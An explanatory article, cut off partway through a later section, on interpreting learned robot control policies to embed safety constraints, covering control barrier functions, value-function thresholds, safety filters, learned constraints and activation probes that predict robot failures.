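# Can Learned Neural Control Policies Be Interpreted Well Enough to Embed Safety Constraints?

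## What is a neural control policy, and what would a safety constraint inside it be?

A neural control policy is a trained neural network that turns what a machine, such as a drone, warehouse arm or car, observes into what it does next. Many times a second, the network receives camera images, joint angles or speed readings and outputs a command for the motors. Engineers use such networks because some tasks, like folding a towel or walking over rubble, are hard to capture in hand-written rules. But nobody writes down the network's behaviour, which makes it harder to check. A conventional braking controller contains a line of code that compares the distance to an obstacle with the distance needed to stop, and an inspector can find that line and check it. A neural policy may make the same comparison, but an inspector would have to work that out from the numbers that make up the network.

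Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained network has learned. In control, a practical question is whether an engineer can identify dangerous situations from a policy, or from something trained alongside it, and use that information to constrain the machine. Most of the vocabulary needed to ask this precisely comes from control theory, which dealt with safe operation long before neural networks controlled robots.

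### The control loop

At each step k, the state xₖ is a list of numbers that describes the machine and its surroundings well enough to predict what happens next. The policy maps this state to an action uₖ. The physics of the system, called the dynamics f, then determines the next state, xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ).

Take a cart rolling towards a wall. Its state is two numbers, the gap g in metres and the speed v in metres per second. Its action is a braking rate a, anywhere from 0 to 5 m/s². Over one step the speed falls by a times the length of the step, and the gap shrinks by the distance covered. That is the whole system, small enough to work by hand, and it shares an awkward feature with real safety problems: the moment when it is too late comes well before the crash. (Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, use nearly the same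 task, a vehicle braking before a static obstacle, as a test problem.)

Real robots rarely receive their state this directly. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned robot control, points out that a camera image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass and friction uncertain. If a cart has only a camera, a single image does not show its speed.

Many policies come from reinforcement learning, in which the network improves by trial and error against a reward, a number that the designer attaches to each step. The cart might earn one point per metre travelled and lose a hundred for hitting the wall. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor γ slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for less. The value function of a policy π gives that expected sum for each starting state:

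V(x) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in x, then follow π]

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives the same definition, except that the sum stops at the end of an episode. In practice, a second network, called the critic, usually learns alongside the policy and estimates the value function V from experience.

### Three places to look

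Safety knowledge could be in the weights, the activations or the value function, and these offer quite different things.

The weights are the numbers that training sets. A cart policy with two inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and one output has about 4,400 of them, counting the offsets added at each unit. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026), a downloadable model for robot control, has 7 billion. Together with a model of the dynamics, the weights determine everything the policy will do from every state. They are therefore the natural starting point for a proof, but they are also the hardest thing to interpret.

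Activations are the numbers the network computes for one particular input. Given a gap of 8 m and a speed of 10 m/s, the first hidden layer produces 64 numbers; with a gap of 12 m, it produces a different 64. If some combination of them rises and falls with the cart's spare stopping distance, the network computes something close to a safety margin, whether or not its later layers use it. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, can test for this. Researchers can also look for such quantities without specifying them in advance by using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. For a camera-driven policy, the activations may be the only place where the speed appears as a number. This matters because people most want help when nobody can write the safety condition as a formula. *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*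 (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of dodging moving obstacles from raw pixels.

The value function, or critic, is separate from the policy and already gives one number per state. It ranks states by how much reward will follow, which is close to ranking them by safety, but the two can differ. A cart parked 50 m from the wall is safe but earns nothing, while a cart 8 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s is about to collect eight points and then lose a hundred. How cleanly the value function separates safe states from doomed ones therefore depends on the chosen reward. The critic may also be unavailable, because developers often discard it after training and a policy that learns by copying recordings may never have had one. Xiaomi (2026), for instance, pre-trained its Xiaomi-Robotics-1 model on 100,000 hours of recorded manipulation, which does not by itself produce a value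 function.

### Failed, doomed and safe

Before anything can count as safe, a person has to declare which states are unacceptable, called the failure states. For the cart, these are the states where g is below zero, meaning its nose has gone past the face of the wall.

Braking at 5 m/s² from speed v, the cart stops in v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10 metres, which is 10 m at 10 m/s. If the wall is 12 m away, the cart has 2 m to spare. If it is 10 m away, the cart can still stop, provided it brakes fully and at once. If it is 8 m away, the cart has touched nothing and every sensor reports normal operation, but even with full braking it hits the wall about 1.1 seconds later at roughly 4.5 m/s. States like this are irrecoverable because no available action can prevent a failure, even though none has happened yet. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, gives the similar example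 of a drone that has not hit anything but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

The safe set contains the states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. For the cart, these are the states with g ≥ v²/10. Hsu and colleagues call this largest possible set the maximal safe set, and allow smaller ones. The failure states and irrecoverable states outside the maximal safe set form the backward reachable tube, which is called "backward" because it is computed backwards in time from the failures. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) explains that it is a "tube" because it collects the states that lead to failure at any moment within a time horizon, whereas a reachable "set" concerns only the final instant. For all-time safety, the horizon goes to infinity.

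Unlike the failure set, the tube depends on the dynamics. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) relies heavily on this difference. Suppose the cart's brakes wear until they can slow it at only 4 m/s². Stopping from 10 m/s now takes 12.5 m, so a gap of 12 m, which used to be safe at that speed, is now too short, even though the wall is in the same place. Anything learned about danger on one machine can be wrong on another for the same reason. Where conditions vary, the cautious approach is to plan for the worst case, for example by using the 4 m/s² boundary if the rail might be wet. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) takes this approach, putting a state in the tube if a worst-case disturbance would drive it to failure whatever the controls.

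It is also easy to forget that the safe set concerns what some controller could do, which may be better than what the trained policy does. A policy that waits until the gap is 9 m before braking will crash from 12 m at 10 m/s, although that state is safe. Hao and colleagues have a separate term, the feasible set of a policy, for the states from which that particular policy stays out of trouble. (They also use "safe set" for any state that violates nothing at present, which would include the cart at 8 m, so it pays to check definitions when comparing papers.)

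### Control barrier functions

Deciding whether a state is safe seems to require reasoning about its entire future. A control barrier function replaces that with a check on the next step. The idea began in continuous time, and Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, extended it to systems that move in steps, with a walking robot as the application. In the form that Tan and colleagues use, a function h that assigns a number to every state is a control barrier function if, for some fixed α greater than 0 and at most 1:

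1. h(x) < 0 at every failure state;
2. at every state where h(x) ≥ 0, some available action u gives h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − α)h(x).

A value of zero or above means safe. Some authors, including Hao and colleagues, flip the sign so that positive values mean violations.

To see why one step is enough, start in a state x₀ with h(x₀) ≥ 0. Condition 2 supplies an action after which h(x₁) ≥ (1 − α)h(x₀). Since 1 − α is never negative, h(x₁) is at least zero as well. But then condition 2 applies at x₁ too, and supplies another action. After k steps

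h(xₖ) ≥ (1 − α)ᵏ h(x₀) ≥ 0,

and by condition 1 the system has never been in a failure state. All the strength is in the words "at every state". Because the condition covers every state where h is non-negative, the system cannot wander into one where the good actions have run out. The guarantee does assume that the controller really applies a qualifying action each time, as Gonzalez-Garcia, Dirckx and colleagues (2026) spell out in *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions*, and that f is the true dynamics.

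For the cart, the obvious candidate is the spare stopping distance:

h(g, v) = g − v²/10

Condition 1 holds, since a negative gap makes h negative. For condition 2, suppose the cart brakes at rate a and covers d metres during the step. The gap shrinks by d. Elementary mechanics says that v² falls by 2ad, so the distance needed to stop falls by ad/5. The new value is therefore

h(next) = h − (1 − a/5)d.

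Under full braking (a = 5), the second term is zero and h stays constant. This satisfies condition 2 for any α, so h is a valid barrier function, and the safe set is exactly the set of states where h is non-negative. When the cart coasts (a = 0), it loses a metre of margin for every metre it travels.

The simpler candidate h = g, the distance to the wall, fails condition 2 because it ignores speed. At half a metre from the wall and 10 m/s, h is positive. A tenth of a second later, even with the brakes fully on, it is about minus half a metre. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) name this as the main difficulty in building barrier functions, because a state can satisfy a geometric constraint even when the controller has no action that prevents a later violation.

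α limits the fraction of its remaining margin that the system may use in one step. With α = 1, the margin at the next state only has to be non-negative. With α = 0.1, the cart may use at most a tenth of its remaining margin per step, so it slows down early and gently.

A barrier function can be valid but too restrictive to be useful. One that is non-negative only when the cart is parked meets both conditions, since a parked cart can stay parked. Hsu and colleagues remark that customers might return a robot that kept itself safe this way. A candidate h, whether an engineer derives it or a network learns it, breaks the guarantee if it classifies a state as safe when failure is already unavoidable. Classifying too many safe states as dangerous makes h less useful but doesn't break the guarantee.

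### Filters, and constraints during training

A safety filter is the standard way to use such a function. It sits between the policy and the motors, checks each proposed action, and changes it as little as possible so that a safety condition holds. With a barrier function, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find, among the actions that satisfy condition 2, the one closest to the policy's proposal. Suppose the cart is at 10.5 m and 10 m/s, so h = 0.5, with steps of a tenth of a second. The policy proposes coasting, which would reduce the margin by a metre and leave h at −0.5. With α = 1, the filter substitutes braking at about 2.5 m/s²; with α = 0.1, it substitutes braking at about 4.7 m/s². At 40 m, the filter would leave the same proposal unchanged.

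The filter doesn't require looking inside the policy. It needs h and a model of the dynamics, and for the cart both fit on one line. Reading the policy becomes useful when nobody can write h down, or when h's inputs, such as the speed of an object in a video, exist as numbers only inside the network. A safety constraint "inside" a policy would then combine a reading with a rule. The reading is a quantity computed from the weights, activations or value function that partly replaces h. The rule determines how the reading changes the machine's actions or its training.

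Those two uses put different demands on the reading. Gao and colleagues note that while a finished policy runs, new observations change its next action but not its parameters. An engineer can therefore test a reading once and expect it to keep its meaning, as long as the machine and its surroundings stay the same. But the policy will also keep proposing the same bad actions, and the constraint has to catch every one.

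The weights change with each update during training, so a probe fitted earlier may no longer measure the same thing. A constraint might also serve either of two separate purposes. It might keep the learner from breaking the robot while it explores, which can be done by wrapping a filter around the learner. Hsu and colleagues describe schemes in which an ordinary learning algorithm that does not account for safety explores freely behind such a filter. Or the constraint might shape the weights so that the finished policy proposes safe actions without a filter. Hao and colleagues modify the update. When the direction that would raise reward conflicts with the direction that would lower risk, they remove the conflicting components before taking the step.

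Constraints also vary in strictness. Wachi and colleagues list seven common formulations. One of the most popular caps the expected total cost of violations, so a cart may occasionally hit the wall as long as the average stays within the cap. Others require the limit to hold at every step with probability one. Researchers use that version when even the learning phase must be safe, for example in planetary exploration or medical treatment.

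### What a reading has to live up to

People who report finding safety information in a network can mean quite different things by it. It helps to separate three standards.

A reading may predict failure. To test this, researchers can run the policy many times and compare the reading in runs that end in a crash with the reading in runs that do not. A difference is evidence that the reading correlates with crashes in the situations tested.

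The policy may act on the reading. The test is to change the quantity inside the network and see whether the action changes to match. A reading can predict crashes even if the policy doesn't act on it. For example, suppose a cart policy receives both gap and speed but brakes whenever the gap falls below 9 m, at any speed. Its early layers may well carry the speed forward, and a probe could then reconstruct g − v²/10 from the activations and forecast crashes very well. Editing that direction in the activations might not change the action, because no later computation depends on it.

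Or the reading may support a proof that conditions 1 and 2, or something equivalent, hold at every state in a declared region, under a stated model of the dynamics. Checking 99.9% of sampled states is not enough, since the recursion above fails if the system can reach a single state where the condition breaks. A proof also holds only under its assumptions. Hsu and colleagues describe safety guarantees as tied to an operational design domain, the set of conditions for which engineers built the system. A proof that assumes a cart can brake at 5 m/s² does not guarantee safety for one that can brake at only 4 m/s².

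These standards are not cumulative. The formula g − v²/10 supports a proof about the cart when a filter is in place, even if the policy ignores the formula, because the filter supplies the safe actions. A policy can also act on an internal quantity that predicts danger poorly.

Which standard matters depends on the use. An alarm that stops the robot or calls a human needs only prediction, but the prediction has to come in time. A detector that fires when the cart reaches 8 m at 10 m/s is always right, but it fires too late to prevent the failure. A filter needs more than a forecast of how the current run will end, because it has to compare actions, including ones the policy would never have chosen. A detector trained only on the policy's own runs has little data on those. Steering, which means editing activations while the network runs to change what it does, works only if the policy's actions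 depend on the edited quantity. Guaranteeing that the machine will not enter a failure state requires a proof, whether the policy is finished or still learning.

A training penalty can start from a reading of the policy's activations that only predicts danger, but using the reading this way makes it unusually likely to become unreliable. The optimiser lowers the penalty, and an update can do that either by making the cart brake earlier or by changing the activations so that the reading no longer tracks the danger.

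## What does a trained value function reveal about which states are safe?

How well a value function separates safe states from states where failure is unavoidable depends on the reward, so Tan and colleagues choose a reward that measures only safety. The exact value function for that reward, minus a suitable constant, is a control barrier function.

### One point for every safe step

Suppose the learner earns one point for every step it spends outside the failure states, and the episode ends when it fails. A failure state is then worth nothing. From a safe state, the best controller avoids failure forever and collects

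1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

From an irrecoverable state, the points eventually stop. If the best controller can delay failure for k steps, the state is worth

1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹ = (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ).

Let H be the most steps by which failure can be delayed from any irrecoverable state. With γ = 0.99 and H = 10, every safe state has value 100 and every irrecoverable state has value at most 9.56. Any threshold R between these values separates the two groups, and h(x) = V(x) − R meets both barrier conditions. At a failure state V is zero, so h is negative. If h is non-negative, the state is safe, so some action leads to another safe state, where h has the same value. The set where h is non-negative is exactly the safe set.

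Setting R = 50 assumes that every irrecoverable state fails within 68 steps, because one that lasts 69 steps has a value slightly above 50. The braking cart needs 4 seconds of full braking to stop from its top speed of 20 m/s, so a cart that only just fails to stop can last almost that long. With steps of 0.1 seconds, that is about 40 steps and a value of 33, well below the threshold. Halving the step length doesn't change the physics, but it raises the count to about 80 steps and the value to 55, so V − 50 classifies a cart that cannot stop in time as safe.

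The exact value function also doesn't measure margin. A parked cart and a cart with exactly enough room to stop both have a value of 100. V stays at 100 until the cart can no longer stop in time, whereas g − v²/10 shrinks as the cart coasts. A filter built on the exact V would therefore intervene at the last possible step, whatever α is.

### How accurate the learned values must be

A trained network only approximates the exact values. Tan and colleagues cover this case with a second theorem, which assumes that the learned V is within ε of the exact value at every state. A safe state might then score as low as 100 − ε and an irrecoverable one as high as 9.56 + ε. A threshold fits between them only if ε is less than half the gap:

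ε < γᴴ / (2(1 − γ)) ≈ 45.

(The paper prints 47, next to a misprinted version of the formula.) An allowance of 45 points on a scale of 100 sounds generous, but the theorem also links the error to α:

α ≥ 2ε / (1/(1 − γ) + ε − R).

With an error of 45, R has to be about 55 and α almost 1, which lets the system use up its entire margin in one step. The experiments used R = 50 and α = 0.1, which require an error of at most about 2.6 in every state, so a low average error is not enough.

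An ordinary neural network cannot achieve this in a continuous state space, because its output is continuous while the exact value jumps by at least 90 points at the edge of the safe set. However long it trains, the network must be wrong by about 45 points or more somewhere near that edge, so the theorem's assumption fails there even at its loosest setting. The learned function could still be a valid barrier function, because the theorem gives only a sufficient condition. For example, g − v²/10 is valid and looks nothing like V. But engineers have to test the barrier conditions directly, because they cannot infer from how well training went that the conditions hold.

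### High returns, poor barriers

Tan and colleagues ran this test on CartPole, a standard simulation in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. An episode fails when the pole leans 12 degrees or the cart strays 2.4 units from the centre. They trained a deep Q-network, which estimates Q(x, u), the total future reward after taking action u in state x. The value V(x) is the higher of the two actions' Q-values.

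They then sampled states and computed two metrics. Validity is the fraction of states at which both barrier conditions hold. Coverage is the fraction that h classifies as safe, and it is low for functions that are valid but too restrictive to use.

The plain network earned an average return of 493 out of 500 across five training runs with different random seeds. However, it met the barrier conditions at only 48% of the sampled states, while classifying 77% as safe.

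Restricting the network's output to between 0 and 100, the range of the exact function, raised validity to 75%. Training the network directly on sampled failure states, with a target value of zero, raised validity to 60% on its own. Ordinary training provides almost no data on these states because the episode ends as soon as the cart enters one. Networks with both changes reached approximately 100%.

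These four settings all started episodes from a wide range of states. A fifth setting kept both changes but used CartPole's usual starting states, and its coverage was lower. Coverage tended to fall as validity rose, and was 48% with the bounded output alone. Some of the drop in coverage is desirable, because the networks without the extra training on failure states classified some failure states as safe.

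None of this shows up in the return, partly because a good policy keeps the pole near upright, so its return depends on the states it visits, while the barrier conditions also cover states it would never enter. Choosing an action also requires only that the Q-values be ranked correctly. If both are 30 points too high, the network still pushes the same way, but V − 50 may have the wrong sign. Good barriers also couldn't be told from bad ones by the average training error, which compares each state's value with the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

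Q-values have a practical advantage because a filter can use them without a model of the dynamics. The filter keeps the proposed action if its Q-value is at least R and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. Tan and colleagues put this filter around a policy that pushed at random. The pole stayed up for about 9 steps on average with the plain network and about 21 with the bounded one. Networks with higher validity generally made better filters, but even the best did not prevent every failure. The researchers explain that validity on sampled states is statistical evidence, and that a proof is impossible while the dynamics remain a black box.

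In a Q-network, these values determine the policy's actions, since it picks the action with the highest value. In many robot policies, a separate network chooses the action. That network learns from the critic during training but does not use it afterwards, so the policy might steer into a state to which the critic assigns a low value.

### When a penalty is large enough

Designers of most learned policies handle safety by subtracting a penalty for failure from the reward. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) worked out when such a penalty is enough. They call a value function safe if every policy optimal for it avoids failure wherever possible and collects as much reward as the best safe policy.

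An optimal policy leaves the safe set only when leaving pays. The reward it collects on the way to failure, minus the discounted penalty, has to be at least as good as what it could earn by staying. If every irrecoverable state fails within T steps, then a finite penalty always makes leaving a losing choice. In discrete time, any penalty above

p* = [r(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + Δ/γ − V₀] / γᵀ

is sufficient. Here r is the highest reward per step in an irrecoverable state, and V₀ is the lowest value of any safe state under safe control. Δ is the highest one-step reward for an action that doesn't lead to a safe state, minus the lowest for one that does.

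Suppose the cart earns a point per metre. At 20 m/s and ten steps a second, it earns at most 2 points per step, and T is 40. A parked cart earns nothing, so V₀ = 0 and Δ = 2. The formula gives a penalty of 104 with γ = 0.99, 290 with γ = 0.95, and nearly 1,500 with γ = 0.9. The penalty must be larger when γ is lower because it may arrive 40 steps after the mistake and is discounted at each step.

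The penalty of 100 suggested earlier for the cart is slightly below the formula's 104, but it still works because the formula is conservative: it assumes that a cart that can no longer avoid crashing earns 2 points on every step until the crash. The cart can travel at most 40 m before crashing, and the discounted penalty is at least 67, so every irrecoverable state has a value below −26. Every safe state has a value of at least zero. A threshold of −10 therefore recovers the safe set from a value function trained on an ordinary task. Massiani and colleagues prove that thresholding works in general if the penalty is large enough. In continuous time, and under extra smoothness conditions, the value function minus the threshold is a control barrier function.

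In theory, a penalty above p* does not reduce the return of an optimal policy that starts in a safe state, because that policy never incurs the penalty. In practice, very large penalties can make learning numerically unstable and discourage exploration.

The limit on time to failure is restrictive. In a mathematical model, a pendulum with a weak motor can stay near its tipping point for an arbitrarily long time before it falls, so no single T covers every state. Massiani and colleagues respond that real machines often don't behave as such models predict, and that engineers can adjust the model accordingly.

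Penalties also work badly when the designer is willing to accept some risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example with two actions, one safe and one that earns a reward and then fails. The designer's risk limit allows the failing action 10% of the time, but no penalty singles out a policy that fails that often. With a penalty below 10, the optimal policy always fails, and above 10, it never does. At exactly 10, both actions are worth the same, so a policy that always fails is just as optimal as one that fails 10% of the time.

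A related problem affects popular algorithms such as soft actor-critic, which add a bonus for keeping the policy's actions random, scaled by a setting called the temperature. These policies give every action some probability, including the unsafe ones, so no finite penalty makes them completely safe. However, *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) proves that a large enough finite penalty makes the policy's most likely action safe. A higher temperature requires a larger penalty.

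With enough penalty, the randomness bonus also led to safer behaviour. The researchers trained a pendulum to lean towards 40 degrees, an angle its motor was too weak to hold. At higher temperatures it settled closer to upright, where more of its actions were safe, and it withstood more noise in its actions during testing. But higher temperatures also reduced performance. They gave a simulated hopping robot a slower gait, and training sometimes ended with a robot that stood still.

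### A barrier function from any policy

The results so far concern optimal values, which are hard to learn. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) shows that the value function of any policy can be used instead, as long as it records the worst future moment rather than the sum of rewards.

Let ℓ(x) be the current margin, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative values in the failure states. For a policy π, let W(x) be the smallest margin the system will ever have if it starts at x and follows π. (So and colleagues use the opposite sign.) W is never larger than ℓ, since the starting state counts too, so it is negative at every failure state. After one step under π, the rest of the run is a part of the original run, so its smallest margin cannot be lower. This gives

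W(f(x, π(x))) ≥ W(x) ≥ (1 − α)W(x)

wherever W(x) ≥ 0, and both barrier conditions hold. No one needs to choose a threshold, and W comes in useful units, such as metres.

The quality of a barrier function built this way depends on the policy. For a cart that always brakes fully, W is exactly g − v²/10, so the formula derived from mechanics is the value function of a very simple policy. For a cart that coasts until the gap is 9 m and then brakes fully, W is −1 m at 10 m/s, whether the wall is 12 m or 50 m away. The second barrier function is valid but much too restrictive, because a cart 50 m from the wall is in no danger at that speed.

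So and colleagues prove that applying a filter built from W to a different policy keeps the system safe from at least every state from which π kept it safe. They then treat the filtered controller as a new π, compute its W, and repeat. For a point mass with limited acceleration, two rounds covered almost the entire safe set. They observed fast convergence but have no proof of it for this kind of value function.

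To train the network, they run the policy from many states and record the worst margin in each run. The training equation also has a false solution, in which every state has the same very bad value, so they avoid it with a discount that is gradually removed during training. They tested the method on simulated systems up to an F-16 model with 16 state variables, and on two real quadcopters. The theorem applies only to the exact W, so a learned version still needs checking.

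*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) extends the idea to random dynamics and to requirements about which states a system keeps returning to. Its reward charges for steps in one set of states and pays for visits to another. (A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average from one step to the next.)

### Computing and repairing barriers at run time

A learned W is specific to the dynamics and obstacles used in training. *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) replaces the network with a simulation, which runs the policy forward for T seconds at each moment and takes the worst margin. This requires a dynamics model but no retraining when the model changes.

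The simulation has to run long enough to include the collision. The cart at 8 m and 10 m/s cannot stop in time, but it still has half a metre left after one second of full braking, so a one-second simulation would wrongly classify it as safe. Knoedler and colleagues prove that the finite-time calculation gives a valid barrier function if the worst moment always falls within the simulated time. For a cart with a top speed of 20 m/s, any simulation longer than 4 seconds is enough. A policy that brings the machine to a safe resting state within a fixed time also meets the condition.

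A filter needs to know how W changes with the state, but taking the worst margin over separate simulated time points gives badly wrong slopes. Knoedler and colleagues instead fit a smooth curve through the points and use its extreme value. They also handle bounded disturbances, and on a real quadcopter they treated the errors in their model as one such disturbance.

Another option is to start with a flawed barrier function and repair it. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) does this with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which computes safe sets over a grid of states. In one version, the algorithm checks whether the best available action at a state can keep h from falling, even under the worst disturbance. If it can't, the algorithm lowers h at that state, and it repeats this until h stops changing. The distance to the wall, g, failed as a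 barrier function for the cart. Starting from h = g, this process would arrive at g − v²/10.

The initial guess can be a learned function, even an unsafe one. A faster variant updates only the regions that need it. Ground robots and quadcopters used these methods to adapt to new obstacles and wind while moving. The guarantee is much stronger than a validity score, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Tonkens and colleagues say this usually limits the approach to fewer than six variables, which is too few for the F-16 model or for camera images.

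### Constraints learned from safe behaviour

All these methods start from a list of failure states, but sometimes nobody can write one. Engineers may instead have recordings of safe operation. *V-OCBF* learns a neural barrier function from such demonstrations without a dynamics model. Inverse constraint learning is designed to recover the constraint itself from safe demonstrations and the reward the demonstrator was pursuing.

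A typical algorithm trains a policy on the same reward without the constraint, then trains a classifier to distinguish the states the policy visits from those the expert visits. If the policy often crosses a patch of forest that the expert always avoids, the classifier marks that patch as forbidden. The process then repeats with the new constraint applied.

Qadri and colleagues prove that learning a constraint from demonstrations of safe driving recovers the backward reachable tube around the trees, not just the trees themselves. The tube is the set of states from which hitting a tree is unavoidable. A driver who never hits a tree also never enters the tube, so "avoid the trees" and "avoid the tube" allow exactly the same policies, and safe driving alone cannot distinguish them. The proof assumes a perfect learning algorithm and an expert who visits every safe state with some probability.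 Demonstrations of many different tasks make the second assumption more realistic.

Qadri and colleagues tested this on a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, with about 200 pairs of start and goal positions. One version of the car had strong control over steering and speed, and the other had much weaker control. The learned constraints resembled the tubes that a reachability solver computed separately, and the weaker car's forbidden region was larger. For the agile car, the tube was almost the same as the obstacle. They suggest that the difference between the tube and the obstacle had gone unnoticed because earlier studies often used agile systems.

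Getting the tube helps an engineer who wants a safety constraint, because it is the harder of the two to compute. But the tube depends on the dynamics, as with the cart's worn brakes. A constraint learned from carts that brake at 5 m/s² requires a gap of 10 m at 10 m/s, but a cart that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 20 m. If an alarm on the cart with weaker brakes checks the current state against the learned constraint, it does not sound at 15 m, when a crash is already certain.

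Retraining under the borrowed constraint is safer. If the weaker cart's policy has to stay out of the borrowed region for the whole run, it must account for its own braking, so it leaves the full 20 m. Qadri and colleagues show that a policy optimised this way is either unaffected by the borrowed constraint or too cautious. The cart with strong brakes would be too cautious under the weaker cart's constraint, keeping 20 m when 10 m would be enough.

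They suggest learning constraints on several machines and keeping only the states that all of them forbid, which might recover the original failure set. For the carts, those are the states forbidden to the cart with the best brakes, so they closely match the original failure set, hitting the wall, only if that cart can stop almost instantly.

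## Do a policy's activations show that a failure is coming?

For policies that come without a value function, researchers have tried to predict failures from the activations the policy computes at every step. Most of this work uses vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions.

### What a probe can show

To train a probe, researchers run the finished policy many times and save the activations from one of its layers at each step. They label the steps, for example with a 1 if a failure follows within 15 steps and a 0 if not, and fit a small classifier to predict the label. The simplest kind computes

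p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w gives each of them a weight, b is an offset, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only w and b and leaves the policy as it was.

If a probe works on new runs, the label can be decoded from the activations. The policy may still ignore that information, just as the cart brakes at 9 m whatever its speed. The probe may also have learned to detect something that is only correlated with failure, such as a dark image or a difficult task.

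Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained probes on OpenVLA, an open VLA with 7 billion parameters. They ran it on five tasks from LIBERO-10, a simulated benchmark of long household chores. It completed 57 of 100 episodes with normal images and 17 of 100 with a black rectangle over part of the view. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.972. AUROC here is the chance that a random step from just before a failure scores higher than a random other step from a failed episode, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. For comparison, they also measured how much OpenVLA's action changed when the image jittered slightly, which had an AUROC of 0.496.

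The test episodes reused the tasks, starting positions and random seed of the training episodes, so the probe may have recognised the scenes. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the same probe scored 0.689. Both figures compare steps within failing runs, so they measure how well the probe identifies when a failure occurs, not how well it separates failing runs from successful ones. On normal images, with the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores, the probe raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per episode.

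### One detector for many tasks

A VLA can attempt tasks that nobody has tested it on, so a detector that needs new training data for each task is of limited use. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a single detector on several tasks and tested it on others. The detector is a network of one or two layers that takes as input the last-layer activations of OpenVLA or of π₀, another VLA. One version scores each step separately and adds up the scores as the run proceeds, while another has a memory of earlier steps. Each training run needs only a success or failure label, so nobody has to mark when a failed run went wrong.

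Gu and colleagues set the alarm threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning past scores into a limit with a known error rate. They record the score throughout a set of successful runs and compute a threshold above it that varies with time. With the error rate set to 15%, a new successful run has at least an 85% chance of staying below the threshold from start to finish. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of failures.

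The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the runs used to set the alarm threshold. A new task breaks this assumption, and on three of the five benchmarks, successful runs on unseen tasks set off false alarms more often than the chosen rate allowed.

The two versions of SAFE had average AUROCs across four simulated benchmarks of 0.81 and 0.82 on tasks they had trained on, and 0.78 and 0.77 on unseen ones. The best alternative scored 0.74 on unseen tasks. On a real robot arm with 13 tasks, the better version scored 0.87 on seen tasks but only 0.64 on unseen ones. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

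### Elapsed time looks like foresight

In LIBERO, an episode stops when the robot succeeds, while a failed episode continues until time runs out. A detector can therefore score well just by counting steps. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), successful episodes took a median of 13 planning steps and failures took 28, and step count alone gave an AUROC of 1.000. Using only the first five planning steps, which every episode reached, the detectors tested in the paper had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.63, none distinguishable from chance.

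Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, worked out how much credit a clock can earn. They use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures that set off an alarm and the share of successes that do not. A clock's balanced accuracy is at most

½(1 + D),

where D is the largest amount by which the share of successes that have ended by some step exceeds the share of failures that have ended by then. If 90% of successes finish within 20 steps and every failure lasts longer, an alarm at step 21 scores 95% without using a single observation.

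On a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, a clock scored 0.971, while FIPER, a published detector that combines unfamiliar observations with uncertainty about actions, scored 0.712. Among runs still going a quarter of the way through, FIPER scored 0.533, and a clock can only score 0.5. However, the clock's alarms come late, and it never significantly beat FIPER on a measure that rewards early alarms.

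To confirm the cause, Li and colleagues ran one policy for 816 new episodes and changed only the rule for ending them. The clock's balanced accuracy rose from 0.500 to 0.965.

Gu and colleagues accounted for this problem in LIBERO by cutting every run to the length of the shortest run of the same task. Their real-robot runs lasted a fixed time whatever the outcome. Cutting removes the clock's advantage within a task, but Li and colleagues found that a clock still scored 0.587 when they pooled the tasks. The cut-off length and the failure rate both differ between tasks, so the length still helps predict the outcome.

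### Warnings that come in time

An alarm that sounds before an episode ends may still be too late to help. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, measured when the warnings came relative to the point after which the policy can no longer complete the task.

They ran OpenVLA 500 times on the ten LIBERO-10 tasks, and 51.6% of the runs succeeded. From the activations of its first layer, averaged over the image, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features, at most 64 of them active at once. A simple classifier then predicted the outcome from the average feature values over the previous 40 steps. They kept 95 runs for testing, 51 failures and 44 successes. (Other monitors start from features that researchers have named, as in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026).)

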